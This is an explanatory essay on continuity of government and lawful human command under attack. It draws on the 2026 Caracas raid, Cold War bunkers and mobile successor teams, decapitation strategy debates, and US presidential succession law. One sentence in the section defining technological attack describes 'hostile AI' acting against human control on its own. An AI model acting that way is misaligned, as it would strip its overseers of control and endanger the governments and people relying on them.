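# Continuity of government and human command during a technological attack

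## What is continuity of government, and what does command require?

Continuity of government is the coordinated effort to keep a government, or one branch of it, performing its essential functions through a catastrophe. It covers the order in which deputies replace leaders who are dead or missing, where they work, and how they communicate with one another, the armed forces and the public. The idea took its modern form in the Cold War, when a missile launched from another continent could destroy a capital in about half an hour. Today, an attacker may be able to achieve some of the same effect without a nuclear weapon.

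In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US forces struck Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of Venezuela. The attack lasted less than 30 minutes, with at least seven explosions, according to Yee, Hranjski and Brown of the Associated Press. Much of the city lost power. Venezuelan law put the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, next in line. Janes' *Venezuela PSUV likely to retain control* recounts that she did not know where Maduro was, and that she telephoned state television to say so and to demand proof that he was alive.

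In *Maduro's deputy demands his release after U.S. arrest*, Debre and Goodman (2026) described a country trying to work out who governed it that day. President Trump announced that the United States would take control, perhaps together with Rodríguez, and indicated that she had already been sworn in as president. State television showed no swearing-in and still captioned her as vice-president. Rodríguez said that the country had only one president, Maduro. The opposition leader, María Corina Machado, called on her ally Edmundo González to take office at once as commander-in-chief. That evening, a Venezuelan colonel could have named four possible sources of lawful orders: Maduro, who was a prisoner, Rodríguez, González and the United States.

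Rodríguez still had a working telephone. In Venezuela's major blackout of 2019, telecommunications and internet access failed along with the electricity, according to *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary on the Caracas raid from the British defence institute RUSI. An official in her position under those conditions would have had the same questions but been unable to phone anyone.

### Three kinds of continuity

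US policy divides continuity into three layers. The standard definitions are in the *Federal Continuity Directive* (2023), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued to executive branch departments and agencies.

- **Continuity of operations** is the effort within an individual organisation to keep performing its essential functions when something disrupts normal work. A pensions office that moves its staff to another building after a flood is practising it.
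- **Continuity of government** is a coordinated effort within the executive, the legislature or the judiciary to keep the most important national functions going during a catastrophic emergency, meaning an event with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption.
- **Enduring constitutional government** is a cooperative effort among all three branches to preserve the constitutional order, including orderly succession. The president coordinates it, but only "as a matter of comity", that is, out of mutual respect, because a president cannot give orders to Congress or the courts.

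A country can have one of these without the next. Every ministry might go on paying salaries and answering letters while nobody in the cabinet could set priorities among them. Or the executive might function while the legislature could not assemble and no court was sitting, so nothing would check its power. Venezuela's ministers stayed on the air throughout 3 January. Debre and Goodman noted that experts were meanwhile debating whether the constitution's rule for an absent president, which requires a new election within a month, applied.

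The White House's *Directive on National Continuity Policy* (2007) confined continuity of government to the executive branch. FEMA now uses a wider definition, which comes from a 2016 presidential directive. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) refers to a newer continuity memorandum, which President Biden issued on 19 January 2025, so FEMA's published wording is older than the latest policy.

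All three layers exist to protect eight National Essential Functions, the tasks that the federal government must not stop performing. The 2007 directive set them out at length, and a brochure, FEMA's *National Essential Functions*, gives them short names, which appear here with the gist of the official wording:

1. Preserve constitutional government, with all three branches functioning.
2. Provide visible leadership, at home and abroad, and keep the public's trust.
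3. Defend the country, and prevent or intercept attacks on it.
4. Maintain foreign relations.
5. Protect the homeland, and bring attackers to justice.
6. Provide emergency response and recovery.
7. Maintain a stable economy and confidence in the financial system.
8. Provide critical government services in health, safety and welfare.

Individual agencies support the functions on this list. Each agency has "mission essential functions" that follow from its own legal purpose, and some have a few that must run without interruption because one of the eight national functions depends on them. A failure in an obscure office can therefore matter a great deal if, for example, that office runs the payment system that the seventh function relies on.

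The second function, showing soldiers and citizens that a government exists, is easy to underrate. Leaders who survive in a shelter where no one can see or hear them have failed at it. Venezuela's defence minister put out a video in combat dress within hours of the raid, and the interior minister went on television in a helmet and flak jacket. Both appearances served this function, whatever other aims the ministers had.

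Speed is the other difficulty. The 2007 directive gave agencies up to 12 hours to become fully operational at an alternate site, but the attack on Caracas took only 30 minutes. FEMA's 2023 directive relies less on timely warning, but an agency that keeps working is of limited use in the first half-hour if nobody with authority can tell it what to do.

### Command as a chain

NATO measures its members against seven baseline requirements for resilience. Its *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024) puts continuity of government first, ahead of energy, food and transport. At a seminar on the requirement, an official described its core as the ability "to make decisions, to communicate them, and to enforce them" (NATO, 2016).

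That formula fits a government whose leader everyone knows and whose messages everyone trusts. An attack on the leadership can remove both conditions, and then command needs six steps:

1. **Learn of the attack.** Someone with authority has to find out that something has happened, and that it was an attack.
2. **Establish who is in charge.** The survivors have to work out which of them lawfully holds power, and the people who will receive orders have to reach the same answer.
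3. **Decide.** The person in charge needs enough information, advice and time to choose.
4. **Send the order.** A channel has to reach the people who will act.
5. **Authenticate it.** The recipients need proof that the order comes from the person entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it.
6. **Carry it out.** The recipients must be alive, equipped and willing.

Command capacity, in this sense, is the ability of lawful human leaders to get through all six.

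Even the first step, recognizing an attack, can be hard. During Venezuela's 2019 blackout, Maduro accused the United States of an "electromagnetic attack". RUSI recounts that most experts instead blamed years of decay and a fire that destroyed the transmission lines between the country's main dam and Caracas. Where the grid fails often, a blackout is weak evidence of an attack, and an official who treats each one as an act of war will usually be wrong. But an official who never suspects an attack will miss a real one, and the country may not be able to recover from that mistake.

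Suppose a vice-president wants an air-defence battery to hold its fire because the next aircraft overhead will be an airliner full of evacuees. If nobody tells her of the attack, she sends no order. If a rival minister also claims the presidency, the battery receives two contradictory orders. She may decide too late because her information is poor, or the line to the battery may be down. If the message does arrive, the battery commander, who has been warned about forgeries, may not be able to tell whether it is genuine, so he follows his standing instructions. Or he may believe it but be unable to reach his launch crews. In each case the battery fires on the airliner, even though five of the six steps may have worked.

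If each of the six steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). For the chain to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step must work more than 98 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and real failures are rarely independent, but they show why an attacker can ignore a government's strengths, such as a deep bunker, and still break the chain by making people disbelieve an order.

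### Four things an attacker can do

An attacker can kill leaders, cut the channels between them and everyone else, listen to those channels, or falsify what they carry.

Killing leaders disrupts the second and third steps. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to disable a state by killing or isolating its leaders, so the term also covers a strike that leaves a president alive but unable to reach anyone. The term was in the American press by 1982. The dictionary entry *decapitation strike* on Word Spy includes an account from that year of a five-day war game in which a simulated Soviet attack "killed" the president in the White House Situation Room. The country could still retaliate at the end of the game, which reassured President Reagan but embarrassed an administration that had been insisting that the country was vulnerable. But retaliation is only part of one of the eight essential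 functions, and a country can retain the ability to retaliate even when its citizens don't know who leads them.

Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) distinguishes attacks on leaders meant to degrade an enemy's command from those meant to bring down the regime. The second kind has a poor record. Hosmer, in *Operations Against Enemy Leaders*, a book for the research organisation RAND, found that direct attacks on leaders had met with only limited success and had sometimes backfired. A former senior US intelligence officer, writing in the Miami Herald in 2026, argued that such killings disrupt an organisation far more often than they destroy it. This offers governments some reassurance, but less than it may seem to, because an attacker who needs only a few hours of paralysis to strike again or take an objective can succeed even if the regime recovers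 within the week.

Cutting channels, whether physically or digitally, breaks the fourth step, and often the first as well, since news of an attack travels over the same lines as orders. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) describes how Russian malware called Industroyer opened circuit breakers and cut power to Kyiv in 2016. The cause of the Caracas blackout is less certain. Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and US officials told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. CyberScoop found that the public evidence weighed against a clean "precision cyberattack". RUSI thinks jamming and graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, played a part, possibly along with cyber effects. It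 doubts that the blackout was decisive, because the raid depended on disabling air defences and there were other ways to do that. Although the raid is good evidence of what confusion at the top looks like, it is therefore only weak evidence of what hacking alone can do.

An attacker who listens in can learn where leaders are, whom they trust, and what they are about to order, though listening alone does not break any step of command. Maduro reportedly changed residence often to avoid capture, but US forces still found him. Seed Daily noted that it was not clear at the time how they did it. RUSI judges that the United States "almost certainly" had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence before the operation. That is an inference, and human informants could equally explain how US forces found him.

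False information in the channels can damage almost any step. A false report corrupts the first step, a false claim to office the second, and a forged order the fifth. In a leaked recording that Firstpost described, Rodríguez says US forces at first told her and her colleagues that Maduro and his wife were dead. She was under pressure at the time to explain why she was dealing with Washington, so her account should be treated with some caution. The difference between death and capture mattered because a president's death leaves a vacancy that someone must fill, whereas Rodríguez said on television that day that the captured Maduro was still the country's only president. If her account is true, the survivors were deciding who was in charge, and whether to resist, on the basis of a false statement from an enemy.

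Listening and falsifying are harder to notice than the other two because they leave the channel working. A person whose telephone line goes dead knows at once and starts looking for another way through, but when someone is listening, every message still arrives on time and in full, so neither end sees any difference. The listener also has reason to stay hidden. RUSI points out that using hidden access to cause a blackout risks exposing it, and the access may be more useful for watching what the other side does next. Some intruders do nothing for long periods. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign exposed in 2023, placed hackers inside US infrastructure networks. According to Fortune, they were to stay dormant until a crisis and then disrupt power and communications.

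A forged order goes further than cutting communications, because it hides the silence that would have warned people. An officer who would otherwise keep asking the capital for instructions stops asking once a plausible order arrives, and acts on it. People usually discover a forgery by comparing it with another source, and few sources may be left after an attack. Trump publicly announced that morning that Maduro had been captured, which would have contradicted any report of his death, but most false messages are not corrected this way.

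### What "technological attack" means here

Four kinds of technological attack can affect command. A cyberattack uses access to computers and networks to cut off, intercept or falsify communications. An electromagnetic pulse, such as the one produced by a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. It can cut off communications but can't intercept or falsify them. In a precision strike that relies on digital surveillance, the attacker locates a leader through phones, cameras and intercepted messages, then kills the leader with a missile or a raiding party. The fourth kind is hostile AI, an AI system or group of systems that works against human control on its own rather than on a state's orders.

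FEMA does not treat technological attacks as a separate class. Its directive takes an "all-hazards" approach, which groups acts of war and technological events with pandemics and space weather, and tells agencies to plan around what they might lose, whatever the cause. This is sensible because a building without power needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker took out the substation, and planners who prepare for one specific threat tend to face a different one. The approach is weaker where the cause can adapt. An attacker, unlike a flood, can seek out the alternate site or send the staff there a false order to go home. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), a companion document on running continuity programmes, partly addresses this by requiring agencies to protect their continuity plans, people, systems and sites against hostile action, and to deny potential adversaries information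 about them.

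## How did Cold War governments plan to keep leaders alive?

Cold War governments first dug deep shelters, then spread officials among many smaller sites. Finally, the United States trained teams of possible presidents to keep moving so that an enemy could not find them all. The shelters dated from when the main threat was bombers, which took hours to arrive. Missiles gave far less warning, and they became accurate enough to destroy a bunker if its location was known.

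Declassified papers show what planners in Washington feared and what President Jimmy Carter ordered. The public account of the 1980s mobile teams is less certain because it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with participants.

### Deep shelters

Under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower, the US government built two large underground installations outside Washington: Mount Weather, in Virginia, and Raven Rock, near the Pennsylvania-Maryland border. Either could serve as the president's wartime command post, according to journalist James Mann's *The Armageddon Plan* (2004). From the mid-1950s, according to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*, air force helicopter crews posed as an ordinary rescue unit, but their real task was to fetch the president. Time adds that thousands of officials left the capital every year during mock nuclear attacks, and Eisenhower met his cabinet at one of the two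 sites.

Congress had its own shelter beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury resort in West Virginia. Construction began in 1959 and took two and a half years and 50,000 tons of concrete, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The shelter had separate chambers for the House and the Senate and a larger room for joint sessions. The Orlando Sentinel's *Bunker spills secrets to public* puts the shelter's capacity at more than 1,100 people. A company that supposedly maintained the resort's televisions served as cover.

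The Greenbrier shelter lay only 20 feet underground, behind walls two feet thick. It could keep out fallout but not survive a warhead aimed at it, so its occupants would have been safe only while Soviet planners didn't know it was there. When the Washington Post revealed the location in 1992, the Deseret News' *U.S. Maintains Secret Bunker for Top Officials* reported congressional leaders' complaint that the shelter had always depended on secrecy. Local people had guessed long before. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* cites a resident who said it was an open secret that nobody discussed with outsiders.

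The resort was also about four hours' drive from Washington, so legislators could have reached it in time only by leaving during a crisis, before any missile was launched. The government came closest to sending them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it was within 12 hours of doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cold War relic a tourist draw*. Evacuating early was risky, because an enemy who saw legislators leave the capital might have concluded that war was coming and struck first.

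### Britain splits up its war headquarters

Britain had the same problem, and its shelter was harder to fill. In 1955, an official committee led by William Strath reported on what hydrogen bombs would do to the country. The government then built a Central Government War Headquarters in old underground workings at Corsham, in Wiltshire. It was meant to be a backup seat of government with a staff of 4,000.

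Missiles and more powerful warheads undermined the plan by making it unwise to gather all of central government in one place. The Cuban crisis also undermined it. Planners had counted on about seven days between the first signs of war and the attack, but the crisis in 1962 led them to think two or three days more likely. That was too short to move 4,000 people to Wiltshire without a visible exodus.

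The replacement, code-named PYTHON, came into force on 1 May 1968. It divided central government into groups and sent each to a different part of the country. Officials chose sites for their existing accommodation, independence from the national power and water grids, protection against fallout and distance from likely targets. The sites included a naval air station, a Scottish castle that had been a civil defence school, and a ship, possibly the royal yacht. The Scottish Secretary had also ordered three car ferries with steel doors, airtight windows and external sprinklers to wash off fallout. Corsham kept a minor role as a place where surviving groups might gather some time after an attack.

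Dispersing ministers under PYTHON made it far more likely that some part of the government would survive, but it meant they could no longer meet in one room and agree. A group that survived the attack might have had to govern for days without knowing whether the others were alive, or whether another minister was already giving orders. This made the second step of command, establishing who is in charge, harder.

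### Why the American shelters stopped being enough

By the late 1970s, officials in Washington no longer trusted their shelters either. President Carter's staff explained why in the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, a declassified document from about June 1980. The locations of the main relocation sites were public, they wrote, so the United States had to assume that the Soviet Union would use as many weapons as it took to destroy them.

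A president might not have had time to reach a shelter. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) presents a secret history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services. The history recorded estimates that high-altitude nuclear bursts and their electromagnetic pulses could cut warning to as little as seven minutes. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until he was killed, or could try to escape, "but not both".

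A drill in June 1977 had already shown how little time there would be. The Federal Preparedness Agency, which was responsible for evacuating the officials in line for the presidency below the vice-president, sent a helicopter for a stand-in attorney general. It took eight minutes to get him from his office into the air. The agency found this encouraging, but doubted that the helicopter would have escaped the explosion. There were also too few helicopters, so some would have had to collect more than one successor, and a single crash or missile could have killed several of them.

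On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter became the first president to take part in a simulated missile attack, which the Joint Chiefs ran as a conference call. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, remembered that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter, who didn't know most of them, asked how he could take advice from strangers. The National Security Archive (2024), which published the records, also relates a general's memory of another exercise from this series, which "ground to a halt" after the officers playing the Soviet side destroyed the American command and intelligence centres.

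False alarms of a nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980 added to the worry, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 30 June 1980 Carter signed a directive on continuity of government, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980). The directive required that "the Presidency" be able to survive repeated attacks over a long period, command the armed forces, negotiate with enemies and allies, and govern at home. The aim was now to preserve the office, whoever held it. Carter ordered a system that could support at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s. FEMA was to work out how to find the scattered successors, talk to them and confirm who they were.

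Leaders had to be able to command for longer because nuclear doctrine changed. In the 1950s, a president might have needed to survive only long enough to give one order. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) explained that strategists no longer thought an arsenal fit only for prompt, massive retaliation would deter the Soviet Union. If a nuclear war might last for weeks, someone had to be able to direct it for that long and then end it.

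### Hiding a president

The paper written by Carter's staff compared several ways to house a successor for 30 days without outside supplies. This is how they rated the main options:

| Option | Survival | Endurance | Ability to govern | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | High | Good | Poor | High |
| Surface ship | Low to moderate | Good | Poor to moderate | High |
| Prepared sites, team stays put | Low to moderate | Good | Good | Moderate to very high |
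| Prepared sites, team moves between them | Moderate to high | Good | Moderate to good | Low to high |
| Unprepared sites, team stays put | Low | Good | Good | Very low |
| Unprepared sites, team moves between them | High | Moderate to good | Moderate to good | Low to moderate |
| Convoy that lives on the road | High | Poor | Poor | High |

The US Navy believed it could convert a submarine to shelter the president, but the president would have had trouble getting aboard in time. Submarines survive by staying silent, and their radios are designed mainly to receive, whereas a president has to send many messages. Connecting the submarine to attack-warning networks would have helped an enemy find it. Heavy radio traffic would also have revealed a ship's location, and a Soviet submarine would probably have followed any ship already known to have this role. The staff also said that leaving the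 continental United States might hurt a president politically.

The staff preferred the sixth option. Each successor would have two to four support teams with portable communications, moving at random among ordinary buildings such as schools and motels. Nobody would prepare the sites in advance, so a spy would have little to notice. The paper described this as a starting point, not the result of a definitive analysis. Even so, the table shows that silence and movement, which help hide a leader, also make it harder for the leader to govern. No design removed this conflict, and the preferred option was a compromise between hiding and governing.

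### The National Program Office

President Reagan took over the project and enlarged it. A secret directive of 14 September 1982 created the National Program Office to run it, supervised by Vice-President George H. W. Bush. The programme was meant to keep a chain of command intact through a six-month nuclear war. Much of the budget went on communications vans that crews could drive to a new place and set up quickly. *Doomsday Plan Dead* (1994), a New York Times story carried by the Roanoke Times, reports that the government shut the programme down in 1994, after it had run for 11 years and cost $8 billion.

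This account of the teams comes largely from Mann. Three teams of 40 to 60 officials would leave Washington for different places once an attack had begun or seemed imminent. Each team had an experienced chief of staff and a cabinet member ready to become president. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then a company executive, both rehearsed the chief of staff role. If the Soviet Union found and destroyed one team, the next would take over. In exercises, each team worked for three or four days, then handed over to the next as though it were about to be hit. The teams travelled at night to a different place each time, and decoy convoys sometimes set out alongside the real ones.

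Some of the cabinet members knew little about defence. Reagan's first agriculture secretary, John Block, was among those who played the president, so the teams practised ways to convince the world that a little-known official was now in charge. One idea was to order an American submarine to surface, because only someone in control of the armed forces could do that. A participant told Mann that the planners also decided to do without Congress, partly because a newly elected speaker of the House might have a better claim to the presidency than the cabinet member they had installed. Mann regards the arrangement as outside the constitution and federal law, which set a different order of succession.

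Mann had good access, and Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, is among the named sources who support parts of his account. ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) also draws on interviews with people who took part in the exercises, but its description of the three teams comes from Mann. Other points, including the decision about Congress, rest on accounts from unnamed participants. Mann describes three teams, while Carter's directive called for five by 1984. Reagan's officials may have scaled the plan back, or Mann's sources may have known only part of it. The declassified record firmly establishes Carter's order and the reasoning behind it, but not how the teams would have behaved in a war.

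### Soviet shelters

Much less is known about how Soviet leaders planned to survive. Two of their bunkers are now museums, one built for Stalin in Samara during the Second World War and the other a Cold War command post deep beneath Moscow. They don't show how many deep shelters the Soviet state had or who would have used them. In the 1980s the Pentagon's public booklet *Soviet Military Power* estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 hardened sites for about 175,000 officials. The Pentagon was an adversary and published the booklet to win support for military spending, so its estimate is weak evidence of the true number.

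Soviet leaders' fears are better documented than their bunkers. Interviews with former officers and officials, cited by Burr, show that the leaders worried deeply about an American first strike on their command system. They had some reason to worry. Mann describes killing the Soviet leadership and cutting its communications as a core element of Reagan's strategy for fighting a nuclear war. Soviet planners responded with a system, often compared to a doomsday machine, meant to preserve the ability to retaliate, which suggests that they did not fully trust their shelters.

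### The argument over decapitation

Four analysts made most of the public case in the early 1980s that American command was fragile. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, argued in "Nuclear Decapitation" (1981) that strategists focused too much on how many missiles each side had and how many would survive a first strike, because surviving missiles are of little use if nobody can give their crews coherent orders. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, and he estimated that fewer than 100, if well aimed, could damage command centres and communications enough to end central control. He concluded that in a severe crisis each side would be tempted to strike first, because an early attack on the other's command system would achieve more than any later attack.

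Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, asked in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* whether leaders could keep a nuclear war limited. According to a condensation that LIN (1983) sent to an early computer mailing list, Ball observed that early American doctrine had concentrated on preventing a war and had paid almost no attention to how one would be fought. He estimated that it would take 50 to 100 warheads to destroy the fixed command centres or cut them off from the nuclear forces. Control depends on precise orders and good information about what has been hit, and he expected both to fail early in an exchange. Attacks would then become less coordinated and less discriminating, whatever the leaders wanted.

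Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), focused more on the days before a war. He argued that warning systems and nuclear forces had become so closely linked that each side's precautions would set off the other's, much as mobilisations had in 1914. He also thought the political leadership served as a safety catch as well as a trigger, so killing the president might remove the main restraint on commanders who already had the means, and in some cases the authority, to fire.

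Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, traced the American command system over several decades in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985). He concluded that its weakness was more serious than the vulnerability of the missiles, which had dominated public debate. A commander who expects to lose contact soon after the first explosions has a strong reason to launch on warning, before anyone can be sure the attack is real. Blair wanted the government to repair the command system before buying more weapons.

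Secret studies had reached similar conclusions long before. Burr quotes a Pentagon evaluation group that in 1971 judged the worldwide command system "highly vulnerable" to a small portion of the Soviet arsenal. That agreement makes Steinbruner's and Ball's figures more credible, though both were estimates of what an attack could do that no one could test.

President Carter's staff thought a Soviet attack on the leadership alone highly unlikely, because it would not have achieved Soviet aims in a war. They expected strikes on command centres to come as part of a much larger attack. An attacker might also want someone left alive to negotiate with, and American war plans included an option that spared the Soviet government for this reason, according to the National Security Archive. Burr asks whether the fears of Soviet capability were exaggerated, and notes that the Soviet submarines best placed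 for a surprise strike were themselves vulnerable to the US Navy. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became defence secretary, suggested that officials had started to discuss such a sensitive subject because many believed command systems would never get the attention they deserved without publicity. That gave them a motive to describe the danger vividly, but it doesn't mean they were wrong about it.

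### When backups share a weakness

Carter's directive assumed that more successors would mean more safety. How much more depends on whether the teams would fail separately or together.

Suppose that a government sends out five teams and that the enemy has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the fate of each team is independent of the others, the chance of losing all five is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

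So at least one team survives about two times in three, even though any particular team will probably die.

Now add a 50 per cent chance that the teams have some weakness in common, such as a type of radio that the enemy has learned to track. If the weakness exists, the enemy finds all five. If it doesn't, the first calculation still holds:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.66

The shared weakness doubles the risk of losing all five teams, to about 66 per cent. That is slightly worse than the 64 per cent risk of losing both teams if there were only two and they were independent. The loss of several backups at once because they share a weakness is called common-cause failure.

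Adding teams does little to reduce the risk from a shared weakness. Ten independent teams would face only an 11 per cent risk of total loss, but a 50 per cent chance of a shared weakness raises that to 55 per cent, and no number of extra teams can bring it below 50. In this example, keeping five teams and halving the chance of a shared weakness to 25 per cent lowers the risk to about 50 per cent. This reduces the risk more than doubling the number of teams would, and it may well cost less.

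The percentages are invented, but groups within the real programmes did share weaknesses. Reagan's teams usually left from the same air base and relied on communications equipment from one secret programme. A 1991 CNN investigation, which Mann cites, aired claims that some of this equipment malfunctioned. PYTHON's sites were more varied (ships, military bases and a castle), so a flaw in one kind would not have exposed the rest. But a spy who obtained the full list of sites would have exposed all the groups at once.

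## Who lawfully takes charge when leaders are killed or missing?

Shelters and mobile teams can keep officials alive, but a survivor also needs a legal claim to power that soldiers and foreign governments will accept. Succession is the legal order in which others take over an office whose holder is dead or unable to act. The United States has a long line of succession, which works well in theory when everyone knows who has died. It is much less clear who should take over when some leaders are injured, missing or out of contact, which is the likely result of an attack on both leaders and communications.

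### The presidential line

Under the 25th Amendment to the Constitution, ratified in 1967, the vice-president becomes president if the president dies, resigns or is removed through impeachment. If the vice-presidency is vacant, the president nominates a replacement, whom both houses of Congress must confirm.

The amendment also deals with a president who is alive but cannot do the job:

1. A president who expects to be out of action, for example during surgery, can hand power to the vice-president in writing and later take it back in writing.
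2. If the president can't or won't do this, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve. The vice-president then becomes acting president at once.
3. The president can reclaim power by declaring in writing that the inability is over. The vice-president and a cabinet majority have four days to object.
4. If they object, Congress must assemble within 48 hours and has 21 days to decide. Keeping the president out of power takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

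Congress sets the order of succession below the vice-president by ordinary law. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the speaker of the House of Representatives comes next (Neale, 2020, *Presidential Succession*). The president pro tempore of the Senate, by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator, follows. Cabinet members come after that in the order in which Congress created their departments, from the secretary of state to the secretary of homeland security. Fortune (2026) counts 18 officials in the line, including the vice-president. To take over, each must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident in the country for 14 years. Anyone below the vice-president serves only as acting president and must give up their existing post to do so.

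Nine US vice-presidents have become president in the middle of a term, but no one further down the line of succession has. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 is therefore untested, and lawyers writing about it mostly argue over how its text would apply.

By custom, one cabinet member stays away as the "designated survivor" when nearly everyone in the line gathers in one place, as they do for the president's State of the Union address. According to Sullivan (2026), this has most often been the agriculture secretary, though President Trump chose his veterans affairs secretary, Doug Collins, in 2025 and 2026. The role carries no special rank, so if anyone higher in the line also survives, that person takes over instead.

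There was no designated survivor on 25 April 2026, when a gunman tried to attack the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in Washington. Officers stopped him outside a ballroom that held the president, the vice-president, the speaker and much of the cabinet. Bogage and Pamuk of Reuters reported that officials had discussed naming a survivor beforehand. The White House press secretary said they had not named one because several cabinet members in the line of succession were already not attending, according to the Washington Examiner's *WHCA shooting exposes concerns over line of succession, Cabinet presence* (2026). But Ornstein and Marshall wrote in *Our Perilous Succession Process* that the only absentee was Charles Grassley, the 92-year-old president pro tempore. Either way, Grassley would have become acting president if everyone in the room had died, because he ranked above every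 cabinet member.

### Hard cases

If the president is alive but no one can reach him, the vice-president can take over under the 25th Amendment. It applies to a president who is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office", which is broad enough to cover capture or a failed communications link. But the vice-president needs the agreement of a cabinet majority, which means finding at least eight of the 15 department heads, and that could take longer than the attack. If the president is dead, the vice-president is already president and needs nobody's agreement. The vice-president may not know which rule applies, because it may be impossible to tell whether the president is dead or only cut off.

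The procedure fails if the vice-president is dead or unconscious, because no one else can start it. *Planning for Presidential Continuity* (Goldstein, 2020) treats these "double officer" cases as a separate problem. The 1947 act lets the speaker take over when both leaders are unable to serve, but it doesn't establish who decides that they are. Jean Parvin Bordewich, a former Senate staff director, warned in The Ripon Forum (2026) that a vice-president who was alive but too badly hurt to serve could block everyone further down the line of succession.

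Successors have tended to hold back when they had no clear procedure for taking over. After an assassin shot President Garfield in 1881, he lived for 79 days, mostly unable to work, and Vice-President Arthur refused to step in for fear of looking like a usurper. President Wilson's stroke in 1919 left him incapacitated for the last 17 months of his term, and his vice-president didn't step in either. The 25th Amendment has since given vice-presidents a lawful way to take over from an incapacitated president, but a speaker or cabinet member next in line would still have no clear procedure for doing so.

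Two people could also each believe, in good faith, that they were president. *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009) opens with a story about such a case. The report is by the Continuity of Government Commission, a private group of former officials and scholars that two Washington think tanks set up in 2002. In the story, an airliner hits the Capitol during the State of the Union address, and the agriculture secretary is the designated survivor. Generals urge him to take the oath, but he hesitates for more than an hour because someone senior to him may be alive under the rubble. He is sworn in at 11 p.m.

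The Commission then asked what would happen if the secretary of state had been alive but out of contact. She should have become acting president, but a secretary lower in the line has already taken the oath. As the Commission reads the 1947 act, a secretary of state who recovers from an injury cannot displace him, but the Commission found no clear answer for one who was only unreachable. Neale summarises the act more broadly, as allowing anyone with a higher office in the line to take over. Until the dispute was settled, both secretaries could issue orders. Proof of identity would not help, since both would be who they claimed to be. The Supreme Court might not be able to help either, because it needs six justices to decide a case and in the story five have died.

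In the main version of the story, rescuers find the speaker injured but fit to serve. At noon the next day he displaces the agriculture secretary, who has been acting president for 13 hours. The act allows this "bumping", in which a speaker or president pro tempore who was unavailable at first claims the presidency later. The wounded president then recovers, takes back his office and collapses again. Neither the speaker nor the agriculture secretary can return, because both had to resign their posts to serve. Power passes to an under-secretary of state, whose right to it is disputed, and then to a newly chosen president pro tempore, the fifth time the presidency has changed hands in about a week.

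The Commission wrote this story to argue for reform and added a complication at every point, so it is poor evidence of how likely such confusion is. But the gaps it depends on are real, and Congress has not closed them. Bumping dates from a time when legislators worried that a speaker might be far from Washington when a vacancy arose. Ornstein and Marshall point out that it would also let a speaker threaten to replace an acting president who refused the speaker's demands. Even if no speaker made that threat, allies and enemies would know that the person giving orders could be replaced within hours.

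The line's other weakness is that all eighteen successors work in Washington, so one attack could kill most of them. The same kind of common-cause failure threatened Reagan's teams. The Commission recommended adding successors from outside the capital, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. President Carter's planners had also wanted to scatter successors, but their plan depended on getting people out of Washington in time. Officials who already live elsewhere wouldn't need to be evacuated.

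Ceremonies make succession harder because they gather leaders in one place. The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003) opens with a scenario set half an hour before an inauguration, as Congress, the Supreme Court and the incoming president assemble. The old cabinet is leaving office then, and the Senate may not yet have confirmed the new one.

### Should legislators be in the line?

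Congress has changed its mind twice about including its own leaders in the line of presidential succession. A law of 1792 placed the president pro tempore and the speaker directly after the vice-president. In 1886 Congress replaced them with the cabinet, and in 1947 it put them back, this time with the speaker first.

The 1947 change was President Truman's idea. He had taken office in 1945 on Franklin Roosevelt's death, which left no vice-president, so the next in line was the secretary of state. Truman wanted an elected official to fill the vacancy because he did not think a president should be able to appoint his own successor. Supporters can also point out that Congress accepted its leaders as eligible in 1792, only a few years after the Constitution took effect. The April dinner suggests a practical argument too, since congressional leaders don't work for the president and may be somewhere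 else when the cabinet gathers with him.

Opponents first cite the Constitution, which allows Congress to choose an "Officer" to act as president. James Madison argued that this meant an executive branch official, and the Commission thought he was probably right. The law of 1792 is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because Congress passed it partly to keep Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, out of the line of succession.

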